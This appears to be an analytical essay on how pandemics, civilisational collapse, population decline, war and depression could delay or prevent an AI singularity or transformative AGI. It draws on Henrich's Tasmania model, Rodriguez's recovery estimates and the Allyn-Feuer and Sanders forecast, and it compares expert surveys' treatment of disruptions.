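If researchers make up a third of the cost of research and computers can partly replace them, research effort falls by about 11 per cent for the year, or about six weeks' work. If computers can't replace them at all, the loss is about three and a half months. If chip production halves for six months, the stock of AI chips ends up 22 per cent smaller than planned, or about two and a half months behind. Even adding the larger research loss to the chip delay gives a total delay of about six months.

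Some of the remaining capacity would go to fighting the disease. Companies can switch computers to other work quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, computing power for that class of models fell by 59 per cent in a week, and OpenAI found that work on other models used about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. A company that lent a fifth of its computers to vaccine research would be about ten weeks behind on computing power while the loan lasted, and it could take the computers back as quickly as it had lent them.

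The assumption about investors matters most. If investors lost confidence and the growth of computing power halved for two years, AI companies would fall a year behind, twice as much as in the worst case above. COVID-19 gives some reason to expect the opposite, since people at home bought more digital services. But AI companies now need far more outside money than they did in 2020, and a long recession could frighten investors.

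### If one person in five dies

Now suppose that the disease kills 20 per cent of humanity within a year and that half of all workers stay at home during the worst three months. The historical curve puts a natural epidemic of this intensity at about once in 5,000 years, though it is little more than a guess so far beyond the data. Suppose also that without the pandemic, a singularity would have come five years later, once the stock of AI chips had grown nearly 400-fold at 3.3-fold a year. The remaining assumptions are that:

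- the world produces no new AI chips for three years, because factories lack staff and materials and other industries need chips more urgently
- a tenth of the existing AI chips fail each year
- growth then resumes, either at the old rate or at half of it

After three years, companies would have 73 per cent of the chips they started with, instead of the 36 times as many they had expected. If growth then returned to 3.3-fold a year, the singularity would come a little over three years late. If growth returned to only half the old rate, or 1.8-fold a year, it would come eight and a half years late. The slower recovery seems more likely, because a smaller and poorer population would have to repair its hospitals, farms and power grids and would have less to spend on data centres.

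Surviving researchers could shorten this delay by continuing to improve algorithms on the old computers. If AI could already sustain its own improvement on those computers, the singularity might be delayed only for as long as the data centres lacked power or people able to run them.

Both versions of this scenario would delay a singularity without halting it, because four-fifths of the world's engineers would still be alive and most of the factories and designs would be intact. But the three years are an assumption that depends above all on electricity. If too few people were left to run the grid and deliver its fuel, chip factories couldn't reopen even with a full staff, and after a few years without maintenance their machines might be beyond repair.

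## The collapse of civilisation and the chance of recovery

If the world's chip factories fell into ruin but somebody eventually built new ones, the loss would delay a singularity but not halt it, even if recovery took a thousand years. A catastrophe would halt it only if everyone died, the survivors never regained the technology they lost, or civilisation kept recovering and collapsing before anybody reached the threshold.

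After a collapse, it is hard to tell whether civilisation has been lost permanently or is recovering slowly. People who had lived without electricity for three thousand years might still build a power station in the next century. The loss would be permanent only if something else, such as an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption, wiped them out first.

The forum post *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that "recovery" has no standard definition, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse. A civilisation that regained the technology of the 1950s, with its hydrogen bombs and room-sized computers, would already have recovered by this definition, but it would be only part of the way to a singularity.

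### Vinge's wheel

In his 2007 talk, Vinge supposed that no singularity had come because the software had failed, and he sketched three futures covering tens of thousands of years. A collapse of civilisation could then keep a later attempt from succeeding.

Vinge called the bleakest future "A Return to MADness", after mutually assured destruction, the policy by which nuclear powers deter each other from attacking. In this scenario, environmental stress drives countries back to nuclear confrontation, deterrence fails one "bad afternoon", and the survivors return to the Stone Age and gradually die out. He doubted the best-known claims about nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause), but pointed out that military planners keep raising the damage they consider acceptable, and that very clever people work on inflicting it.

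In "The Golden Age", the population declines peacefully to about three billion and people live well for thousands of years. Vinge feared that a third future, "The Wheel of Time", was much more plausible. In it, disasters and recoveries alternate, and archaeologists and people who salvage old software become especially important. He reasoned that nature keeps changing, that our own technology can do terrible damage, and that even the best planning eventually fails.

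The argument relies on the length of time involved. If the chance of a collapse were only 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of 10,000 years without one would be about 1 in 22,000. But this gives no reason to think that civilisation would recover after each collapse. Vinge admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles", except that the worst could probably kill everyone. He couldn't say how severe a collapse would be or how long recovery would take. He listed three earlier works of speculation, including his own novel, and asked for better references.

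Whether such a cycle would halt a singularity depends on how long a civilisation can survive with the means to destroy itself. Suppose it takes 80 years to get from nuclear weapons to a singularity, and the risk of collapse is 1 per cent a year throughout. Each attempt then has about a 45 per cent chance of success, and 95 per cent of such worlds would succeed within five attempts. The cycle would usually delay a singularity for a very long time. But if each collapse used up resources and so halved the next attempt's chance, about a third of these worlds would never succeed.

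### Tasmania

Survivors of a collapse might live in small groups cut off from one another. Something similar may have happened in Tasmania, which people had reached on foot from mainland Australia. Rising seas drowned the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago and cut them off. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, estimates that their toolkit had about 24 items when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

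Henrich thinks the Tasmanians lost complex skills because too few people were learning them. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of them. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short, β how much copies vary, and N how many learners are in contact with each other. A skill improves if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577) and decays if N is smaller. The threshold is about 620 learners when α is seven times β and about 1,700 when it is eight times β, so a slightly harder skill needs far more people.

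About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children and older people, allows for men and women learning different crafts, and estimates 800 to 1,000 learners. With 800 learners, the Tasmanians would keep the first of those two skills and gradually lose the second.

The archaeological record seems to fit. About 7,000 years ago, people at Rocky Cape left one bone tool for every three stone tools. By 4,000 years ago, they left only one for every fifteen, and bone tools vanish about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear at about the same time, though Henrich acknowledges a rival theory that these bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

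He doesn't think the cold explains the change, because people in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, had far more equipment in a harsher climate. They had nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps using seven different tools. Their population was also at least twice as large, and they stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools may simply have been adequate for the way they lived. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, go further. Citing later work by Read and Claes Andersson, they argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make: you break a long bone and rub the end on something rough. Afterwards the Tasmanians still wove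 baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder. (Henrich calls the canoes crude rafts.)

Vaesen and colleagues also reject the model's account of how people learn. Children in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where everyone copies only a parent, population size makes no difference to skill. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection, calculating that if some people copy their parents and others copy the best, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. His formula, however, assumes that children who copy a parent lose no skill on average, which is optimistic. Learners can also practise more when good teachers are scarce.

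Of eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations, such as the danger of running out of food, six found no effect of population on the complexity of tools or culture. The theory that population size matters did poorly in these tests, although a count of a group's members can miss the outsiders they learn from.

The objection about bone points seriously weakens Tasmania as an example. If the Tasmanians never had boomerangs, they can't have forgotten how to make them. But the critics haven't shown, or tried to show, that a few thousand people could maintain an industrial economy.

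Neither side gives a minimum population for advanced technology. Henrich's threshold applies to one skill at a time, whereas industrial societies divide work among specialists. An economy with 10,000 specialities would need a million specialists if each speciality took 100 people to sustain, or ten million if each took 1,000, plus everyone who feeds them. Vaesen and colleagues note that specialists can master harder tasks because they have fewer to learn, which supports a lower number. Books also preserve part of what the best practitioner knew, even when no pupil is as good.

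### What survivors would have

The survivors would first have to avoid extinction. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez gives the most detailed estimates in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* She considers extinction within a generation "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity dies and the infrastructure survives. She still calls it "fairly unlikely" if 99.99 per cent die and the survivors face wrecked infrastructure and temporary climate change. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

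Her main reason is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose eight million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all the groups die out is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45 per cent.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that each surviving group faces independent risks. A local flood threatens one group, but a long winter or a disease that persists in animals could threaten all of them. Rodriguez says that such correlations would raise the risk. She calls her work a first step and reports that she spent one or two hours on the danger of violence after a collapse.

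People who survived the initial disaster could live on stored food. With billions of survivors, it might last from a few weeks to a year, but with 1 per cent of today's population it could last years, giving people time to learn to farm. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and some of the survivors would know how to do it. Survivors would also have crops that took thousands of years to breed.

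*Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) is an interview about what would follow a collapse of civilisation. Survivors could melt down scrap metal and take machines apart to see how they worked. Books would rot within years in humid places but could last for centuries in dry ones, and Rodriguez expected dozens of libraries or more to survive even a nuclear war. If 90 per cent of people died, the population would return to its old level in about a century at the growth rate of the 1960s, or in 240 years at rates typical of early farmers.

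Rodriguez was struck by how quickly Hiroshima and Nagasaki restored basic services, with trains running by about the second day. She recognises that the comparison is imperfect. Those cities could get help from the rest of Japan, but there would be no outside help after a global collapse.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks that humanity would probably recover even if 99 per cent of people died, though it might take centuries. He worries more about whether the survivors would find enough coal to industrialise again.

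### The odds of recovery

In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez estimated a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of regaining technological civilisation if the survivors' descendants had gone back to hunting and gathering. She thought farming was likely to return because it began independently in several regions once the climate settled after the last ice age. The return of industry was harder to judge because industry has begun only once.

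Some historians think that the Roman Empire or Song China came close to an industrial revolution. Others think that Britain's industrial revolution depended on a rare combination of cheap energy, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's best guess for the average time between the start of farming and an industrial revolution was 10,000 years, and her pessimistic guess was 90,000. She then assumed that surviving knowledge and equipment would make progress between three and 90 times as fast. This shortened the wait to 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on her pessimistic one.

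Finally, she estimated the natural risk of extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year and calculated the chance of surviving the wait. (For the full 33,000 years it comes out nearer 96 per cent than 97.)

The high percentages therefore depend mainly on natural disasters being rare. In 2019 Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, and two co-authors used the 200,000-year history of our species to argue that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. At that upper limit, humanity would have a 68 per cent chance of surviving 33,000 years. Rodriguez's calculation also assumes that industry always returns if people survive for long enough. When she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that it was outdated and that she now considered stagnation somewhat more likely. She worried most about extreme warming that made farming difficult for many thousands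 of years.

### Coal, skill and chips

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. Rodriguez mentioned a mine, which she remembered as being in Montana, with more coal near the surface than people burned in the first 60 or 70 years of the Industrial Revolution. Survivors could also make charcoal, as Brazil does on a large scale. The shortage therefore seems unlikely to prevent one recovery, but it would become more serious with each of the repeated cycles of collapse and recovery that Vinge describes.

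A worse possibility discussed in the interview is that the survivors industrialise on coal, damage the climate, and then have too little oil and gas, and too few people to make the electronics for solar or nuclear power. Rodriguez agreed that this was one of the most plausible routes to stagnation or repeated collapse.

Practical skill is harder to preserve than books. Europeans could see Roman concrete all around them for centuries without knowing how to make it. Rodriguez says that during the Cold War, spies obtained plans for a missile technology, but their own country failed to reproduce it. She found it hard to name an essential skill that only a few people have, partly because the knowledge needed for something like a power grid is spread over so many workers and manuals. This protects the knowledge from the death of any one person, but after a severe collapse, the people who each know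 a small part of the job may be living on different continents.

Advanced chips combine all these difficulties. ASML's best machine for printing them has more than 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers. Because those suppliers also rely on computers, survivors would have to begin with simple transistors, as engineers did in the 1940s, and use each generation of machines to help make the next.

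It took 65 years to get from the transistor to the graphics cards used to train AlexNet, in a world with billions of people to provide engineers and customers. If a collapse left 80 million people and the population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would take about 460 years to reach eight billion again. Survivors might not need that many people, because they would know that such chips are possible and roughly how they work. Rodriguez nevertheless thought they would be much less likely to regain sophisticated electronics than simpler and more useful technologies. A society with steam engines, vaccines and radio could reasonably be described as recovered and still be unable to train a sizeable neural network.

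Today's AI probably wouldn't help much with recovery. Hard disks and memory chips rarely keep data for more than a few decades, so the trained models would be lost unless somebody kept copying them. Research papers printed on good paper might survive longer, but by then there might be no working machines that could run the programs they describe.

### When the researchers run out

Progress could also stop without a disaster. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones modelled innovation in a population that keeps shrinking. Because people produce ideas, each generation adds fewer new ideas than the last, and the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. Living standards stop rising while the population dwindles, an outcome Jones called the "Empty Planet".

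The earlier model of research effort shows why. If the number of researchers falls at a steady rate η, and nothing else changes, all the research that will ever happen adds up to

1/η

years of work at today's level. A decline of 0.5 per cent a year leaves 200 years' worth. With g for the present growth rate of technology and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find, technology can never exceed today's level by more than a factor of

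(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

If technology now grows by 1 per cent a year and β is 3, close to an estimate for the American economy, the limit is less than twice today's level. The limit for AI could be far higher. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year and β at about 1, the same slow decline would allow a further gain of about 220-fold.

A shrinking population therefore halts a singularity only if the threshold is far away or the decline is fast. In the earlier example, a singularity needed 32 years' work at the initial level. If the number of researchers fell by 0.5 per cent a year from the start, the singularity would arrive after about 35 years instead of ten. If the number fell by 4 per cent a year, only 25 years' worth of work would ever be done, and the singularity would never arrive.

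The number of researchers also needn't fall as soon as the population does, since a larger share of people could go into research. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak in the 2080s. Jones's result therefore gives little reason to doubt a singularity in the next few decades, but it would matter a great deal after a long delay, or if the survivors of a collapse had too few children to replace themselves.

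But AI could replace the missing researchers, a possibility Jones himself raises. The number of computers can grow even as the population shrinks, and AI could help without doing all the research. If it made each remaining researcher 1 per cent more productive every year, it would cancel out a 1 per cent annual decline in their numbers.

AI that could do all the research would remove the limit, but only if people built it before they reached the ceiling, and we can't assume they would. They would also need enough workers to run power stations and chip factories, unless machines had taken over those jobs too. A shrinking society that had automated only its laboratories could still run short of chips.

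## A forecast that put odds on war, pandemic and depression

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. Unlike most AGI forecasts, theirs gave separate odds that war, pandemics or an economic depression would delay it past that date. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, whose doctorate was on semiconductor physics, worked at OpenAI. They entered the essay in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, whose judges thought the chance was between 10 and 45 per cent.

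### Ten conditions

The forecast defines transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of training it and of any robots it needs. It must also be in use on a large scale by 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person would not count if it were too expensive to run, even if it wrote respected scientific papers.

A singularity might not require cheap, widespread automation. An AI that cost $1,000 an hour would be too expensive to use as a cleaner, but a company might pay that for a first-rate AI researcher, and such researchers could be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt this. They argue that AI companies could already hire millions of clever people and don't, so money is scarcer than talent. Still, their 0.4 per cent is a forecast about cheap, widespread automation, and the chance of a singularity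 by 2043 could be much higher.

The forecasters listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied these probabilities. They then did the same for 2100.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn new work faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
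| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| **These five together** | **1.1%** | **57%** |
| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% | 90% |
| Early AGI does not cause or advise a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
| Depression does not | 95% | 98% |
| **These five together** | **38%** | **72%** |
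| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The forecast for 2043 is low mainly because of its technical conditions. If those were certain to be met, it would rise from 0.4 to 38 per cent. If nothing could derail AI, it would rise only to 1.1 per cent, and removing just the risks of war, pandemics and depression would bring it to 0.7 per cent.

The lowest figure, 16 per cent, comes from a comparison with the brain. They estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, and that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, so AI would probably have to use far less computing than a brain does, which they considered possible but unlikely.

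For chips and electricity, they considered seven cases and treated them as equally likely. In the easiest, AI needs fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers and less than one large power station, and in the hardest, it needs more than a billion wafers and 10,000 power stations. They thought the easiest cases were almost certain to be achievable and the hardest almost impossible, and the average probability across all seven was 46 per cent.

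### The odds of derailment

The first two of the five derailments are decisions, which Chalmers would call motivational defeaters. The other three are disasters, and war is the largest.

The war estimate depends mainly on Taiwan. In 2021 six superforecasters gave a median chance of 14 per cent that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended this to 15 years by assuming the same risk in each five-year period:

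1 − 0.86^3 = 36%

They also consulted Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose users put the chance of an invasion by 2035 at 40 per cent. Their own estimates would have been about 30 per cent for an attack on Taiwan and 10 per cent for a global war. But they thought a country about to lose a race for AGI would have a reason to attack, so they settled on a 40 per cent chance of some kind of severe war. They gave such a war a 75 per cent chance of delaying transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30 per cent chance of derailment, or a 70 per cent chance of avoiding it.

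The step from 14 to 36 per cent is arithmetically sound, but a clash at sea could kill 100 people and leave every chip factory running. The superforecasters' answer is therefore an upper limit on the chance of an invasion, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat it almost as an estimate of that chance. They are right, however, that an invasion could stop the factories without damaging them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that nobody could run its plants by force, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

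For pandemics, they estimated a 5 per cent chance of derailment by a natural disease and another 5 per cent by an engineered one, so the chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. They put the chance of a natural pandemic like that of 1918 at about 18 per cent over 20 years, assuming new diseases emerge three times as often as before. At the historical rate it would be about 5 per cent. They thought most such pandemics would not delay AI enough to matter, because the disease might be mild, vaccines might arrive quickly, or AGI might come first. The forecasts they found for a very deadly engineered pandemic implied a risk of 2 to 6 per cent. They chose 5 per cent, near the top of that range, because AI could help people make pathogens.

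For depressions, they counted one in about 200 years of American history, which gives a 10 per cent chance over 20 years. They assumed that half of all depressions would cause too long a delay, leaving a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one. The evidence from the Great Depression is mixed. Engineers invented plenty in the 1930s, and Jurvetson saw no effect on the long-term trend in computing, but American patent applications fell by more than 40 per cent and didn't regain their peak until the 1960s. One critic found no sign that more recent financial crises had slowed AI, and thought that perhaps one crisis in ten would derail it, instead of one in two. That would raise the 95 per cent to 99.

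### Whether the ten figures can be multiplied

A forecast that multiplies the odds of enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. If ten steps each have an even chance, the chance that all succeed is about one in a thousand. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of the Republican nomination by imagining six stages with even odds at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is a strong one, so his odds at the sixth are better than even. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite this mistake and say they avoided it, because each of their figures assumes success in the earlier steps.

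In an online debate over the forecast, critics argued that better algorithms, cheaper computing and better robots look like parts of a single trend, so a world that managed the hardest step would probably manage the others. If the five technical steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all five succeeding would be that of the hardest one, 16 per cent instead of 1.1, and the overall forecast would be 6 per cent.

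Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their estimate for chip production, for instance, would have been far lower if they had not assumed success in the earlier steps. They also pointed to their 41 per cent for 2100 to show that the method can produce a high number. It can, but that doesn't show that they allowed enough for the links between steps. Most of the figures for 2100 are 90 per cent or more, and multiplying such high figures lowers the result little, even if the steps are closely linked.

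A 62 per cent chance of derailment seemed much too high. If the technical steps have only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding by 2043, then in the rare cases where they do succeed, they will usually do so just before the deadline. That would leave very little time for a war or a pandemic afterwards.

They answered that the derailments don't have to come afterwards. The first five figures give the chance of transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the last five give the chance that nothing does. A pandemic in 2027 would therefore count if it delayed AGI from 2042 to 2045.

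This makes the order of events consistent, but it weakens the case for some of the numbers. They raised the odds of war and of engineered pandemics partly because of what governments and criminals might do once AGI was close or already existed. That danger belongs mostly to the later part of the period, even though they expect expensive AGI to arrive well before cheap AGI. In estimating the odds of war, they also assumed that the world would still depend on Taiwan, although by the fifth step companies would have built chip factories on a vast scale, perhaps in many countries. They accepted that this might make their figure too pessimistic. If the chance of avoiding derailment by war were 85 per cent instead of 70, the overall forecast would still be only 0.5 per cent.

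Disasters may also be linked. The First World War, the Depression and the Second World War were hardly independent. If pandemics and depressions derailed AI only in worlds where a war had already done so, the chance that none of the three derailed it would be 70 per cent instead of 60.

A bigger omission is that shocks can speed AI up, as the Second World War sped up the development of electronic computers. One critic suggested that a race between governments, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive AGI, or an economic boom that attracts investment could do this. If each had a 5 per cent chance of putting delayed AI development back on schedule, there would be a 14 per cent chance that at least one did so, and the forecast would rise from 0.4 to about 14 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the forecast would be about 3 per cent.

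Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they had not explicitly allowed for such events and that allowing for them was reasonable. The critic conceded that, on their technical figures, most scenarios miss the deadline by decades and the rest barely meet it, so making a late scenario meet the deadline takes far more good luck than the bad luck needed to delay an on-time one past it.

Another critic objected to multiplying probabilities at all, since a war only delays AGI. On this view, a war adds years to the timeline, a boom removes some, and AGI misses the deadline only if the total runs past 2043. I find this the most useful way to think about derailments. Someone who expects transformative AGI in 2030 has 13 years to spare, so even a delay of eight and a half years, as in the earlier scenario where a disease kills one person in five, would not push it past the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders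 give high odds of derailment because they think AGI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come in the last few years. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to reduce those odds substantially.

### The technical assumptions in late 2026

Three years later, the technical half of the forecast looks too pessimistic, at least for work that people do on a computer. It put a 40 per cent chance on nobody having the necessary algorithms by 2043. OpenAI's president believes his company already has AGI. Many people disagree with him, and OpenAI's agents still often need help with longer tasks, but the disagreement is now about how reliable existing systems are.

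The evidence is mixed. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, covers a surge in AI companies' revenue and a breakthrough in mathematics by OpenAI, but also AI's continuing struggles to run a business. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected progress on this kind of work to be slow, because the results of a decision may take months to appear and a computer can't easily simulate them.

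The cost estimate has held up worst. A critic pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 already wrote text for much less than $25 an hour. At 2023 prices, it produced 1,000 words for about eight cents. The comparison with the brain is also hard to reconcile with what cheap computers now do. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips performs a little under 10^16 calculations a second, and it rented for roughly $20 an hour in 2025. If a person's work took 10^20 or 10^21 calculations a second, that server would be at least 10,000 times too slow to do it. Yet servers of about this size run models that write working software for many customers at once.

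Other forecasts based on the brain have gone wrong by underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on two of them, Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's. Both were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but they assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200 per cent. Making up a 100,000-fold shortfall takes 44 years at 30 per cent a year, but only ten and a half at 200 per cent, which means tripling every year. Faster progress doesn't guarantee that AI will soon do every job for $25 an hour, because algorithms may improve quickly at writing software and slowly at managing people.

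Their doubts about the physical world have held up better. As a warning, they listed more than 20 predictions about self-driving cars, made by companies and experts, that had proved too optimistic. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but most cars still need a driver. No robot on sale can do most manual jobs, and their definition requires AI to do nearly all of them.

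The derailments matter more if the technical outlook improves. With the technical steps at 1.1 per cent, all five derailments together lower the forecast by only 0.7 percentage points. If the technical steps had a 50 per cent chance, the same derailment odds would lower it by 31 points. But those odds would fall, because an earlier AGI would leave less time for a disaster to strike first and more time to recover before 2043.

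### Five years or twenty-four

The formula used earlier for human-caused epidemics, 1 − e^(−hT), also shows how much the length of the wait matters for other interruptions. To find the hazard rate h from a forecast, we can turn the formula round. If p is the chance over T years, then

h = −ln(1 − p)/T

A 10 per cent chance of derailment by a pandemic over 20 years gives a hazard rate of about 0.53 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of derailment is 2.6 per cent for somebody who expects AGI in 2031, five years away, and 12 per cent for somebody who expects it in 2050, 24 years away. The table shows the same calculation for the other two disasters.

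| Cause of derailment | Over 20 years, as estimated | Per year | Over 5 years | Over 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 1.8% | 9% | 35% |
| Pandemic | 10% | 0.53% | 2.6% | 12% |
| Depression | 5% | 0.26% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Any of the three | 40% | 2.6% | 12% | 46% |

These conversions are only illustrative. The figures from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the chance that a pandemic happens and pushes transformative AGI past 2043, not the chance of a pandemic alone, so they depend on how close to 2043 AGI would otherwise have arrived. A one-year delay would prove a forecast of exactly 2031 wrong, so milder and more common pandemics would count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate an 18 per cent chance of a natural pandemic like that of 1918 over 20 years, which converts to about 5 per cent over five. But if a forecaster says only that AGI will arrive by 2043 and expects it in 2031, a pandemic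 would have to delay AGI by more than ten years to prove the forecast wrong.

The yearly risk of war may not be constant either. If rivals are more likely to attack when AGI is near, a five-year wait could include as much of the dangerous period as a longer one, so the risk of war over those five years could be well above 9 per cent.

At the combined rate in the table, the chance of at least one derailing war, pandemic or depression in the 77 years from 2023 would be 86 per cent. Yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give these disasters only a 16 per cent chance of preventing transformative AGI by 2100. They reason that research could still recover in time after a delay of decades, so a disaster matters over such a long period only if it leaves people permanently unable or unwilling to build AGI. The later deadline allows more disasters, but the extra time for recovery has a larger effect.

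### Forecasts that leave disasters out

In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) observed that people thinking about AGI usually imagine it arriving in a world much like the present one. To counter this habit, he listed things that might happen first, including a pandemic, a major nuclear exchange, a solar storm that knocks out the world's power grids, and a general slowdown in science. He and Asya Bergal also built a button that generated a random future using odds the user chose.

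The button treated events as independent, a weakness that critics also saw in the ten multiplied figures. Kokotajlo suggested generating five years at a time and revising the odds before generating the next five, so that a pandemic in the first period could make a war more or less likely in the second.

Surveys of experts have mostly asked respondents to assume that no disaster will interrupt research. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom told the researchers they surveyed in 2012 and 2013 to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2040. The research group AI Impacts used the same condition in its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 1,714 answers to its main question, taken together, gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance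 by 2047. A year earlier, the date for a 50 per cent chance had been 2060.

The condition is sensible if the aim is to learn what AI researchers know about AI, since they have no special knowledge of war or pandemics. But it doesn't define a major disruption. One researcher might exclude only a nuclear war while another excludes anything as bad as COVID-19, and it is unclear whether a government ban on training large models would count. Two people with identical expectations could therefore give different dates.

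By contrast, Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). A quarter of those who replied said never. The question didn't ask them to assume anything about disruption, so some of them may have been thinking of a catastrophe and others of a technical barrier.

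In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a forecast with another kind of condition. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, its experts' median date was 2050 and its superforecasters' was 2047. The median estimate of the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80 per cent. The condition excludes worlds where a disaster prevents AGI for the rest of the century, but includes those where a disaster only delays it within the century. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent.

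Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* *AI 2027*, the group separates its model's raw output from his "all-things-considered" forecast of when AI will match the best human experts at virtually all mental work. An all-things-considered forecast should already include the chance of a war or a pandemic, so adjusting it for disasters would count them twice.

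The targets differ as much as the conditions do:

| Forecast | What the AI must do | Treatment of disasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | most professions, as well as a typical person | assumes none | 50% by 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | every task, better and more cheaply than people | assumes none | 50% by 2047 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour, on a large scale | estimates their effect | 0.4% by 2043 |
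| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | mainly non-physical jobs, better than nine in ten professionals | excludes those that prevent AGI before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |

AI Impacts told its respondents to consider only whether the technology was feasible, so an AI in one laboratory could meet its definition, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not count such an AI. AI Impacts' definition is still stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey in the same series, describes the departure from Müller and Bostrom's definition as deliberate.

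The surveys also had different respondents. Only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom were among the 100 most cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and might be expected to think it was near. The seven-year gap between the forecasts of 2040 and 2047 therefore doesn't show that researchers changed their minds.

### Putting the disasters back

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, we need to know the chance of a disruption and how long a delay it would cause. The AI Impacts survey is a convenient example because its two dates roughly fit a constant 2.9 per cent annual chance of AGI from 2023, which gives a chance of about 33 per cent by 2037.

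Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance, the figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for a severe war, that a disruption comes before AGI and delays it by ten years. In a disrupted world, AGI arrives by 2047 only if it would otherwise have arrived by 2037. The unconditional chance by 2047 is therefore

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 33% = 43%

The chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2051 instead of 2047. If the disruption stopped research for good instead of for ten years, the second term would be zero, the chance by 2047 would fall to 30 per cent, and it would not reach 50 per cent until about 2085.
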